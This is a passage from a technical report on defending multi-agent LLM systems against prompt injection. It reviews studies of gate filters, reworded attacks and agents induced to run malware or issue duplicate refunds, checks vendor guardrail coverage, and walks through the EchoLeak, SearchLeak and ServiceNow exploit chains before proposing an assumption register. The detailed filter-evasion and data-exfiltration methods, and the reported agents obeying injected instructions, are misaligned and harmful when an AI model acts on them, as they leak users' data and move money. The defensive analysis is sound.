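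Owned protection can also vary with the model used. The memory gate blocked all 30 attacks in one group of stored notes on both Qwen and Llama, but none of the same group on GPT-5. The researchers suggest the models' earlier behaviour may have changed the text that reached the gate. That is possible, but they had planted the notes themselves, and the gate always produces the same result for identical text. A difference between their cloud and local set-ups would explain the difference between models at least as well.

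### Removing one gate at a time

The gates had their clearest effect on direct attacks. On Qwen, 24 of 30 attacks succeeded without gates (80%) and 1 succeeded with all the gates running (3%). On Llama, the number fell from 23 of 30 (77%) to 3 (10%). On GPT-5 it fell from 10 to 5, which could be chance.

The researchers then repeated the test with one gate missing at a time. Without the gate on the user's message, the success rate returned to 73% on Qwen and 77% on Llama, and the other gates blocked something in only three runs on Qwen and two on Llama. Removing any other single gate left both success rates unchanged. So the system has gates at six handoffs but roughly one layer of defence against an attack in the user's message.

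The later gates probably fail because the planner has already rewritten the attack in its own words, though the paper doesn't trace this step.

A removal test that finds no change can mislead. If two gates would each have stopped the same attacks, removing either one alone makes no difference, and a team might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. Here, removing the input gate showed that the other gates weren't backing it up. The researchers ran removal tests only on direct attacks, so the study doesn't show whether anything backs up the gate on tool results.

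Small differences in these tests mean little. With the full set of gates, GPT-5 let through 5 of 30 direct attacks in the main experiment but 2 of 30 in the removal series, although the configuration was the same. At this sample size, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Rewording the attack

Hossain and colleagues also wrote direct attacks that avoid the stored phrases. One is a request, worded as a quality check, to join two words with an underscore, which produces the marker. These attacks succeeded in 67% of runs on GPT-5 and 57% on Llama, both with and without the gates. On Qwen they succeeded in 60% of runs with the gates and 63% without.

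The gates blocked one of 30 reworded attacks on GPT-5, one on Qwen and none on Llama. All six gates use the same 20 phrases, so later gates miss the same attacks as earlier ones. Azure's own filter, which had stopped six of the plain direct attacks on GPT-5, stopped none of the reworded ones.

Other kinds of check did better against reworded attacks. A language model used as a classifier reduced their success rate to zero on Qwen and Llama and to 43% on GPT-5. SmoothLLM, which runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt, reduced it to between 13% and 20%. Both check only the user's message, so they would miss attacks in the attachments and notes that ChannelGuard covers. The obvious next experiment is to put different kinds of check at each handoff, which the researchers recommend but didn't try.

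Three of the 20 stored phrases contain the test's own marker, which could have made the gates look better than they are. To check this, the researchers replaced the marker in the tool and memory attacks with random text. The gates still blocked 90 of 90 on Qwen and 88 of 90 on Llama, so they were responding mainly to the surrounding wording. However, that wording came from a small set of templates, and only six of the 20 phrases blocked anything on those two models.

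The fixed templates also made the partial block look more effective. Attacks in tool results always came at the end of the text, so keeping only the first two sentences removed them. Direct attacks came before the user's question, so the same rule could pass on the attack and cut off the question. Of the user messages shortened this way, only 77% were safe on GPT-5, 51% on Qwen and 41% on Llama. Attackers could presumably also get past the rule in tool results by putting the payload first.

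Harmless markers make such experiments safe and easy to score. But a model may be more likely to print a meaningless word than to pay out £400, in which case the test overstates the danger. The test could also understate the danger, because a plausible refund request looks more like ordinary work than a demand for a strange string does. The rates from these experiments are therefore more useful for comparing layers than for predicting fraud.

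### A guard before the model or after it

A team that can afford only one guard might ask whether to put it before or after the model. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tests both designs. In the first, a coordinator classifies the user's message and refuses suspected attacks before the main model runs. In the second, a guard checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The tests used 55 attacks and two old models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B.

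Without a guard, 20% to 30% of the attempts succeeded. Either guard reduced the rate to zero, as did a plain list of rules.

Every option scored perfectly, so the experiment can't rank them. The rules came from the same collection of attacks that the researchers used for testing, so the rules' perfect score was close to guaranteed. The headline total of 400 attempts includes 200 with the guard switched off. The paper gives no false alarm rate, and a guard that refused everything would have scored just as well. Comparing the two positions would require running both guards on the same attacks, with attacks hard enough that each guard misses some.

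### What agents accept from each other

In the shop, the planner gives the worker instructions and accepts the worker's reports as true. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of such trust in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to make agents install malware by running a command that decodes and runs a hidden program. The command reached the agent in the user's prompt, in white text in a document that the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent that had read such a document.

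One study tested 18 models available in July 2025. Nine came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each), Anthropic (Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus) and Google (three Gemini models). The rest were Mistral, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Seventeen of the 18 ran malware when the user's prompt asked for it, 15 when a document did, and all 18 when another agent did.

These percentages are shares of models, not attack success rates. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt, each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. Models counted as vulnerable could therefore differ greatly in how often they obeyed the prompt. A model that obeyed 5% of the time would have had a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable over 18 runs (1 − 0.95¹⁸), and one that obeyed 20% of the time would almost certainly have been counted.

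The evidence that other agents add extra danger comes from very few models. Llama 4 resisted both the prompt attack and the document attack, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the document attack. The attack succeeded against all three in the test with two agents.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, but their experiment doesn't quite isolate that effect. The second agent's only job was to execute what the first one sent, which makes it a dependent stage much like the shop's refund step. The wording also changed, because the first agent removed the attacker's persuasive text and forwarded only the command. A cleaner test would give one agent the same words in the same role and change only the named sender. It would also help to record separately whether the first agent forwarded the command and whether the second agent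 ran it, as Wang did with the marker.

Five of the models recognised the user's request as malicious and ran the program anyway, which is evidence against relying on a model's own judgement as a check.

### Measuring the messages between agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often such attacks work. Their system analyses financial documents with six agents: an orchestrator that assigns the work and one agent each for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They identified 14 attack routes and tried 50 payloads on each. The four routes through messages between agents succeeded in 26% to 36% of attempts. These rates are far below 100%, but the definitions of success differ too much for a direct comparison.

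They then added four defences, first one at a time and then together:

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filter at every agent's boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
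| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

This comes close to a coverage matrix with measured results in the cells. Signing messages gave no protection against attacks through tool results, so a team that used only that defence would have left its most dangerous route unprotected. Overall, the attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%.

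Paul and Nandy say that their filter examines every message entering or leaving an agent, so it is puzzling that the filter alone left attacks through messages at 31%. The effect of signatures is also surprisingly large. A signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. If a poisoned delivery note misleads the shop's worker, the worker will still sign its misleading summary. Signatures should therefore stop forged messages but not bad content that an agent passes on in good faith, and at least one of the routes involves a compromised agent misleading the next. The provenance record may have made the difference, but the paper doesn't explain how.

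The single and combined results also allow a rough test of whether the four defences work independently. If each stopped the same share of attacks regardless of the others, 6.6% of attacks through tool results and 1.3% of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination would get past all four. The measured rates were 4.6% and 3.4%. The coordination attacks that got past one defence may also have been harder for the others to stop, but 3.4% of 150 attempts is only about five attacks.

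The arithmetic also raises doubts. Weighting the four combined rates by the number of routes gives an overall rate of about 3.2%, not 4.2%. Four routes with 50 payloads each make 200 attempts, so every rate for tool results or messages should be a multiple of 0.5%. Three of them (2.8%, 4.6% and 1.2%) are not. The researchers may have averaged the results in a way they don't describe.

The models are old by 2026 standards (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), and each undefended figure is the highest of the three, so the baseline looks worse than it would for a typical model. More importantly, the researchers refined their payloads against the instructions in the agents' prompts before adding the defences. The 4.2% therefore comes from attacks that were not adapted to the defences, and Paul and Nandy warn that adaptive attackers may do better.

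### Attacks that build up over several steps

Most of these experiments use a payload that states its demand outright. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that work through several connected steps while the agent carries on with its proper task. The attacks targeted Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, in the software those companies ship. The payloads entered through files, memory, tool descriptions, tool results or skills (packaged instructions). The recorded runs included any helper agents that the main agent called.

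In one case the agent had to issue two refunds and note that a third order had already been refunded. The response to the first refund contained an extra passage claiming that the third order's refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the genuine records and found that they matched, so it refunded the order again, for $3,612.59, and listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

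The agent checked only the parts of the story that were true. A refund step like the shop's could confirm that the order exists and that the customer paid that amount, and still let the payment through. To block the payment, the step would need a rule against refunding an order twice, enforced by code that doesn't make exceptions based on the agent's explanation.

The collection contains 479 confirmed attacks. A model planned each one using the record of a normal run, and the researchers kept only those that achieved their goal. The collection shows that such attacks are possible against current products in many settings, but it gives no success rate because it excludes failed attempts.

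Liu and colleagues used the recordings to test auditors, which are checks that read the history of the whole run just before each consequential action and decide whether to allow it. An auditor can connect a refund with a passage the agent read several steps earlier, which the shop's intake filter can't do. Their own auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 5, identified 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. The best earlier auditor they tested with the same model identified 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%.

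Even at the lower false alarm rate, the auditor would interrupt 17% to 22% of honest runs at least once if each has three consequential actions and the errors are independent. The recordings contain at least three such actions per run on average.

These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show what an agent would do after a block, such as trying another way to make the same payment. The attackers also weren't allowed to target the auditor, although it is a language model that reads the same poisoned text as the agent.

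## What deployed systems document and how they have failed

Researchers can put checks anywhere in a laboratory pipeline, but a team that builds on a commercial product gets checks where the vendor put them. The vendor's documentation usually lists those places. These lists are good evidence of where checks run, but not of how many attacks the checks stop or how many customers have noticed the gaps.

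### Where OpenAI's guardrails run

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for building systems of one or more agents. According to *Guardrails and human review*, a page of OpenAI's developer guide, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool guardrails run only on the tools they are attached to.

Suppose the shop uses this toolkit. The planner starts each run and writes the reply, so the team attaches the intake filter to it as an input guardrail and the reply check as an output guardrail. The worker is a later agent in the same chain. The planner and worker use function tools to open attachments, read and write notes, and pay refunds. Under OpenAI's rules, the handoffs look like this:

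| Handoff | Does a check run? |
|---|---|
| Customer's message to the planner | yes, the intake filter |
| Planner's instructions to the worker | no |
| Attachment to the worker | only if the tool that opens it has a guardrail |
| Worker's summary to the planner | no |
| New note to the memory | only if the tool that writes it has a guardrail |
| Saved note to the planner | only if the tool that reads it has a guardrail |
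| Refund request to the refund step | only if the refund tool has a guardrail |
| Reply to the customer | yes, the reply check |

Without tool guardrails, only the start and end of the chain have checks. If the team gave the worker its own guardrails to protect the middle, they would never run, because the worker neither comes first nor writes the final answer. A reviewer could easily mistake them for working layers, since they would still be in the code.

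An ordinary change can also switch off a check. If the shop puts an agent in front of the planner to sort messages by language, the planner's intake filter stops running because the planner no longer comes first. The reply check stops if another agent takes over writing the replies.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the reference page for the toolkit's JavaScript version, adds that an input guardrail receives the same input as the agent. The intake filter therefore reads saved notes if the shop's software adds them to the customer's message before the run begins, but not if the planner fetches them through a tool. The two designs look the same to a customer but need different entries in the coverage matrix.

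Tool guardrails work on functions that the developer defines, but not on tools that OpenAI hosts or on the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and edit files. If the worker opened delivery notes with a hosted tool, the team couldn't attach a guardrail to that tool.

The rule for human approval is more useful. When a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool executes, even if an agent deep in the chain calls it. Requiring approval for the refund tool would therefore cover every route to a refund. However, OpenAI's sample program prints the name of each pending action and then approves it without asking anyone. That keeps the demonstration short, but if a team copied the code, its pending actions would run without human review.

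A sample on the reference page shows a guardrail meant to block requests for maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so it blocks everything except those requests. The developer guide's version of the sample is correct. Both versions let the message through if the checking model returns no verdict, whereas the guide's advice to developers of cybersecurity agents is to block an action when a review fails. A few test messages would reveal either problem.

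OpenAI also warns that applications built with the toolkit don't inherit Auto-review, which reviews proposed actions in Codex. Auto-review is part of Codex rather than the model, so a developer who has seen it stop a risky command there can't assume that the same model's actions will be reviewed in their own application.

### Checks that run alongside the agent

Input guardrails in the JavaScript toolkit run in parallel with the agent by default, so the customer doesn't have to wait for the check. If the guardrail detects an attack, it stops the run, but OpenAI warns that the agent may already have run tools by then.

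A parallel check can stop the reply and any action that hasn't started. That is enough if the agent can do only harmless things before the check finishes, such as looking up an order or drafting an answer. The check can't recall a payment or an email that has already been sent, and a poisoned note that has reached the agent's memory stays there until somebody deletes it.

The effect on the miss rate depends on timing. Say the intake filter misses 5% of attacks and normally finishes well before the planner can pay a refund, but on 3% of messages a busy server makes it finish too late. If those delays are unrelated to what the filter detects, the share of attacks it fails to stop in time is

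$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.03 \approx 7.9\%.$$

Counting how often the guardrail triggers would still give a 5% miss rate, because the guardrail does trigger in the late cases. The team would have to count refunds instead.

Developers can make the guardrail finish before the agent starts, and OpenAI recommends this when starting the agent is too costly or risky. The shop could instead let the planner read and draft during the check and hold back only the refund until the check finishes.

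The same problem arises when software streams a reply, showing the text while the model is still writing it. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of a reply until the guardrail has checked it, and an asynchronous mode that sends the user text while the check continues in the background. NVIDIA's guardrail software has a similar option. The example in its *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* processes a reply in chunks of 200 tokens and turns on a setting named "stream_first", which presumably sends text before checking it.

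### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is the AWS service for running models from many developers. Its customers configure a guardrail, which can include filters for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information, and then name that guardrail when they call a model. Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and it has guardrails of its own. The products differ most in how they treat tools:

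| Content | OpenAI's Agents SDK | Bedrock, through its Converse interface | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | first agent only | yes, unless the developer marks only other text | yes |
| Tool result | only with a tool guardrail | no | agents only, in preview |
| Values in a tool call | only with a tool guardrail | no | agents only, in preview |
| Final reply | last agent only | yes | yes |

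The Bedrock column comes from AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, which also lists tool descriptions as unchecked. AWS notes that its services may vary by region. In the shop, the guardrail would check neither the refund request nor a delivery note that arrived as a tool result.

The guardrail skips the worker's summary if the developer returns it to the planner as a tool result, but checks the same text if the developer pastes it into an ordinary message.

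Developers can narrow the check further by marking some of the text, for example to examine only the latest message in a conversation. AWS states that once a developer marks anything in the messages, the guardrail skips the rest entirely, but later on the same page it says that a word filter still reads unmarked text. The page is also inconsistent about system prompts, the operator's instructions to the model. A table lists them as checked, but a later passage says that the guardrail ignores them unless the developer marks them. A shop that loaded saved notes into the system prompt would need to test whether the guardrail checks them.

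AWS explains in its guidance on prompt attacks that text needs to be marked because the developer's instructions resemble a user's attempt to override them, and the filter must distinguish the two. In AWS's example, the filter examines only the user's marked text.

The guidance on marking includes a written assumption that some content is safe before it reaches the prompt. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* describes a prompt that combines the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documentation and a user's question, and suggests that checking only the question may be enough. This is reasonable if only careful staff can edit the documentation, but not if the same search starts to return customers' attachments or pages from a wiki that outsiders can edit.

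A team can detect some of the skipped text from the guardrail's trace, a record of each check that includes the number of characters the guardrail read and the total. In AWS's example, it read 39 of 72 characters, and the other 33 were an unmarked instruction. After testing whether tool results count towards the total, the shop could log both numbers and investigate any difference.

A guardrail can mask names and email addresses in a reply, but the trace keeps the original values. If the shop's logging software relies on the guardrail to remove personal data, it will store that data in the traces.

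### Adding checks around tools

AWS acknowledges the gap around tools in a blog post, *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, which includes sample code for Amazon's agent toolkit. AWS also warns that guardrails around each model don't inspect data passing between agents at the tool layer, so one agent can pass bad content to the next. The sample code calls a guardrail before the agent starts, before each tool call and after each tool result.

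The code covers less than the post describes. AWS presents the check before the agent starts as covering user input, data from other agents and retrieved documents. The code reads only the text in the most recent user message. Before a tool call, it checks only values stored as plain text, so it would skip a refund amount stored as a number. (A content filter couldn't judge whether the amount was right anyway.)

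The check on tool results could mislead a team more seriously. The code labels each result as output, so the guardrail applies its output policies. If the shop had set up prompt-attack detection only for input, the code would check every delivery note, but not for prompt injections.

AWS also offers checks that developers can call at any point, including before a tool runs and after it returns. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the checks return scores, and the application must do any blocking. AWS's *Concepts* states that they accept only text, with at most ten blocks per message. A photographed delivery note would need to be converted to text first.

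AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* lists embedding and reranking models among the models that can't have a guardrail. Search systems use both to choose which documents an agent reads.

### Microsoft Foundry and changing defaults

A Foundry guardrail can act at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Microsoft still labels the two tool points as previews and offers them only for agents. If the shop called a model directly and ran the tools in its own code, the guardrail could act only on the user's input and the final output.

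Prompt Shields, the part of Foundry that detects injections, scans the user's input for direct attacks. It scans both the user's input and tool responses for indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in documents. With the preview enabled, it could therefore scan a delivery note that Bedrock's guardrail would skip. Microsoft doesn't list the tool call among the places it scans, so if Prompt Shields missed an injection, it wouldn't check the resulting refund request.

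When developers set up an agent in Foundry, they state whether it calls external tools. If they answer yes, Microsoft enables checks on tool responses, along with spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from instructions. The whole system then depends on that answer remaining true. If the shop's team truthfully answers no and adds a parcel-tracking tool six months later, someone has to remember to update the answer.

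A guardrail's defaults can also change without a team editing its configuration. Agentgateway, which passes an application's requests to model providers, can apply Bedrock's guardrails on the way. According to one copy of its documentation, the check on requests reads tool results by default. In another copy, presumably for a different version, the default covers only system prompts and ordinary messages. An upgrade could therefore add or remove the layer that checks tool results.

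### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by fetching relevant emails, files and chats and adding them to a model's input. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found that a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential data to the outsider's server. The attack worked once the recipient asked Copilot a question that caused it to fetch the email, and it didn't require them to click on anything.

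The flaw, known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an attack past every control in its way. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of how it worked. The middle column below is inferred from how each part behaved, and Microsoft's designers may have known about some of the weaknesses.

| Stage or check | What its design relied on | Why that was false |
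|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | attacks read like commands to an AI | the attackers worded the email as instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI |
| Fetching of emails and files | email that passed the classifier can safely sit beside internal documents | the email told the model to take secrets from those documents |
| Removal of outside links from replies | links use the most common notation | Copilot's page also displayed links in a second notation, which the filter didn't recognise |
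| Browser's list of approved sites for images | approved sites don't pass data on to others | a Microsoft Teams service on the list fetched any address it received |

The model put the stolen data into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to display the image, it sent that address to Teams, which sent it to the attacker.

The link filter failed because it interpreted the reply's text differently from the program that displayed it. The malware scanners that Jana and Shmatikov tested failed in the same way. The step that fetched emails was a dependent stage because it placed an outsider's email and internal documents in one input and relied on the classifier to make that safe.

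Ravia's account also shows how an adaptive attacker works through a set of layers, using each obstacle to decide what to try next. The researchers' first version of the attack needed the employee to click a link. Using an image removed the need for a click, but the browser's list of approved sites blocked it. They then searched the approved sites for one that would forward data, and found a SharePoint service that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation. The Teams service needed no invitation.

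Copilot had to fetch the email before any of this could happen. The researchers made it more likely to do so by repeating their instructions under many headings, such as staff holidays and onboarding, so that different parts of one long email would match different questions. They also told Copilot not to cite the email as a source, which removed the employee's best chance of noticing it.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory in June. The paper also mentions changes that remove images and links in the second notation from incoming outside content. Those changes wouldn't be enough by themselves, because an email can describe a link in words and have the model write it. Little public information exists about what else changed. Microsoft's entry, as copied in the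 GCVE vulnerability database, lists the product but no version.

Reddy and Gujral take most of their details from Aim's report, so the two accounts aren't independent. Aim also sells guardrails, which gives it a reason to stress that existing ones failed. Microsoft's fix and advisory are better evidence that the flaw was real.

### SearchLeak

A year later, Microsoft patched another flaw in the same family of products (CVE-2026-42824), which it rated critical. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes how the security company's researchers used the flaw to steal data through Copilot's enterprise search after an employee clicked one link.

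| Stage or check | What its design relied on | Why that was false |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and link filters | links to a Microsoft address are safe | the link did lead to Microsoft, but it carried the attacker's instructions |
| Copilot's search page | a search query comes from the employee | the attacker had written the query into the link, and Copilot ran it when the page opened |
| Conversion of code in the reply to harmless text | nothing acts on a reply until it is complete | the browser requested an image while Copilot was still writing |
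| Browser's list of approved sites for images | approved sites don't pass data on to others | Bing's image search fetched any address it received |

The check on Copilot's reply worked as its designers intended. When Copilot finished writing, the software turned the dangerous image code into plain text. Anyone inspecting the finished reply would have found it safe, but the stolen data had already left. This is the streaming problem in a deployed product, and it did not depend on the check failing to recognise an attack.

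The last row matches one in EchoLeak's table, except that Bing replaces Teams. The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Microsoft might have reviewed the list after EchoLeak and missed that Bing forwards data, or it might have closed only the Teams route. Either way, anyone who had recorded the assumption that approved sites don't forward data after EchoLeak would have had a reason to test every listed site.

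Varonis stresses that the attack chain needed all three flaws, in the search page, the reply check and the approved list. A sound control at any one of these places would have stopped it, so the layers did make the attack harder to build. For the same reason, fixing one flaw stops the demonstrated attack and can look like a complete repair, even though the other two remain available for another chain.

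The researchers' demonstration extracted the subject line of an email, which can contain a login code. Varonis says the method could reach anything the employee could find through Copilot, including files and meeting notes. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, confirms that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems. Varonis advises other developers to clean a streamed reply as it is displayed rather than afterwards.

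### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Agents in its Now Assist product can find and recruit one another when they can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security products for such platforms, found that text in a ticket could cause an agent to recruit others.

He created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. The user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. An administrator then asked a harmless agent, whose job was to categorise tickets, to process it.

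| Stage or check | What its design relied on | Why that was false |
|---|---|---|
| Injection protection | it recognises instructions in a ticket | Costello had it switched on throughout, and the attack still worked |
| Categorising agent | a ticket's description is information to summarise | the description contained orders |
| Recruitment of other agents | an agent asking for help is doing the user's task | the request for help came from the ticket |
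| Record-keeping agent and access rules | whatever happens in an administrator's session is what the administrator wants | the agents used the administrator's rights to do what the ticket's writer wanted |

The record-keeping agent copied a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. In other tests, Costello made agents give administrator rights to a user and send data out by email.

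The access rules stopped the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly, but they couldn't stop the agents, which by default act with the rights of the person who started the conversation. The shop's refund step trusts the planner in much the same way.

The Hacker News (2025) reported ServiceNow's position that the system works as intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain the risk. That view has some merit, because customers buy these agents to work together and can restrict them. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

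But ServiceNow's defaults favour the attacker, because they put agents deployed in the same place on one team and make them discoverable. According to AppOmni, customers often don't realise this grouping has happened. New documentation helps the administrators who read it, but everyone else is still relying on the same assumption as before.

Costello chose the agents and gave them to an administrator, so his test doesn't show how common this arrangement is in real installations. He also notes that the attack works only where tools run without human approval. The case does give unusually clear evidence of what the designers knew, because ServiceNow confirmed that it intended agents to recruit one another, though it may not have foreseen that a stranger could direct the recruitment through a ticket. In the two Copilot cases, outsiders can't tell whether anyone at Microsoft had noticed the dependence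 between stages.

ServiceNow did fix another flaw in Now Assist that AppOmni also found. CyberScoop lists the corrected versions and reports that ServiceNow had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix.

### Demonstrations and attacks in use

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the ServiceNow attack were all demonstrations by researchers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that SearchLeak was being actively exploited when the flaw became known. Victims would have struggled to notice either attack, because EchoLeak looked like a broken image and SearchLeak like an odd search result. Microsoft could look for traces on its own servers, so its statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than an absence of complaints would be.

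Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that the target was Microsoft's live service. Researchers ran the attack and reported it privately.

Criminals have tried prompt injection too. McHugh describes a malware sample, found in circulation, that contains text intended to make AI file-analysis tools report that the file is harmless. A security team might use such a tool to decide which files a human analyst examines, and the analyst would then depend on a verdict the attacker had tried to influence. McHugh calls the sample an attempted injection, so it is evidence that attackers are interested in the method, but not that it works.

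These three disclosures don't give a failure rate. Researchers publish the attacks that succeed and rarely report how many they tried first. Ravia's account doesn't show whether Copilot's classifier had stopped ten thousand malicious emails or almost none before Aim's got through. Dividing the disclosures by the number of deployed agents wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because researchers concentrate on famous products and outsiders don't know how many similar flaws vendors fixed quietly. Microsoft could estimate from its own records how many attacks each layer stopped.

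## Recording and testing what each stage assumes

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both worked partly because approved websites passed data on to others. A tester can check each approved site for this, but someone first has to write down that the design relies on those sites not doing it. An assumption register is a maintained list of what each stage assumes about the others, with the test that supports each assumption. It supplements the coverage matrix by recording why the team left a cell empty.

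### Contracts between parts of a system

Programmers have recorded such assumptions for decades. In design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer developed in the 1980s for the programming language Eiffel, each routine has a precondition, which its caller must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the routine must then satisfy. A precondition for the shop's refund step could be that the order exists and that total refunds on it, including this one, do not exceed what the customer paid. Software can test both conditions before every payment.

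The first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, is the standard example of an unchecked precondition. Engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, including a number conversion left unprotected because the value couldn't get too large on Ariane 4's flight path. On Ariane 5's path, the value grew too large, the navigation system shut down, and the rocket broke up within a minute of liftoff.

Assume-guarantee reasoning applies the same idea to whole components. An engineer shows that a component delivers a guarantee $G$ as long as everything around it satisfies an assumption $A$. A handoff is sound if the upstream guarantee implies the downstream assumption:

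$$G_{\text{up}} \Rightarrow A_{\text{down}}.$$

The implication fails for the shop's refund step because that step assumes every request is based on a genuine claim, but the intake filter's guarantee covers only customers' messages.

Writing down what each stage assumes can also reveal that two stages rely on each other for the same check. Suppose the refund step's designer assumes that the planner has verified the amount, while the planner's designer assumes that the refund step will reject a wrong one. Each stage could pass its own review even though no stage verifies the amount.

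A filter that uses a language model can't guarantee that a message is free of injections, so its side of the contract has to be a measured rate. Suppose a stage needs several guarantees to hold at once, and guarantee $i$ fails on a share $\varepsilon_i$ of cases. Then

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) \le \sum_i \varepsilon_i.$$

For example, another customer's address stays private only if the reply check recognises it and finishes before the web page shows the text. The check misses 2% of such addresses. If it is also late on 3%, up to 5% could leak, even if the failures are correlated. The error rates of the things a stage depends on add up, whereas the miss rates of redundant layers multiply if the layers err independently.

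Safety engineers also look for causes that could disable several safeguards together, such as a shared power supply. They often express this risk as a beta factor, which Yang describes as the conditional probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause disables the others too. Suppose the shop's intake filter and reply check both call the same provider, each is unavailable 1% of the time, and the beta factor is 10%. Both are then down about 0.1% of the time, ten times as often as if their outages were independent. A register that names each control's supplier makes such overlaps easy to spot.

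The register also takes its payload classes from threat modelling, in which a team goes through a design and asks what an attacker could do at each point. The practice of attaching a test to every claim comes from safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use.

### What current guidance asks for

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, announced a Top 10 for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). The list includes memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and "cascading failures", in which false signals spread through automated pipelines. These risks arise at handoffs, which suggests that a register needs entries there.

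A separate threat guide from OWASP addresses the subject more directly. It lists threats according to developers' answers to a series of questions, such as whether the agent acts through tools and whether it works with other agents. In one scenario, an attacker sends a request around a loop of interdependent agents until the system grants extra access "under the assumption of prior validation". In another, a fraudster persuades individual agents to approve an identity that a system-wide check would reject. The guide describes each scenario in a sentence or two and gives no measurements.

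Vendors mostly give advice about where to validate. AWS's *Design principles* calls for validating user inputs, memory reads, tool inputs and outputs, and messages between agents, and adds that the agent itself "is not a trust boundary". Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* recommends validating data before storing it in memory. A team that validated data only before storage would repeat the mistake behind second-order SQL injection. The cheat sheet also suggests considering a separate model call to summarise untrusted content. Any stage that reads the summary then depends on the summariser, and the register needs an entry for that dependency.

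The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays", selections of controls for particular uses. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists single agents and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses, but its only outline, from January 2026, is for predictive AI. The project therefore doesn't yet offer agent developers guidance on whether to record dependencies between controls.

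*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) provides something like a coverage matrix for the whole field, sorting 116 papers into a grid of seven parts of an agent system and four timescales. Seven of the 28 cells had no published defence, and three of those seven contained documented attacks. The exact counts are uncertain because one person did all the sorting and companies may use defences they haven't published. No benchmark in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions, so the shop's team would have to write its own tests for stored notes.

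Chu also argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. For example, an intake filter cannot detect a poisoned note that never passes through it. Late checks can still stop early attacks, because a limit on refunds applies however the attacker's request reached the planner. The same survey comes with a format for an agent bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of components. An inventory can supply names and versions for a register, but a team could list every filter it owns without noticing what other stages rely on those filters to do.

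### What an entry contains

The register works best with one entry per handoff, because a single stage can read several kinds of content and assume something different about each. The shop's six parts could form 30 ordered pairs, but only eight handoffs matter. An entry needs seven fields:

- what the stage reads, and in what form, such as a page image, extracted text or parsed values;
- the payload classes the team has tested at this point, with the number of attempts and successes;
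- what the stage assumes earlier stages have done;
- who supplies the control behind that assumption, which may be the team, a model provider, a cloud provider or nobody;
- what happens if the control is missing or returns no answer;
- the test, stored so that someone else can repeat it;
- the changes that void the entry.

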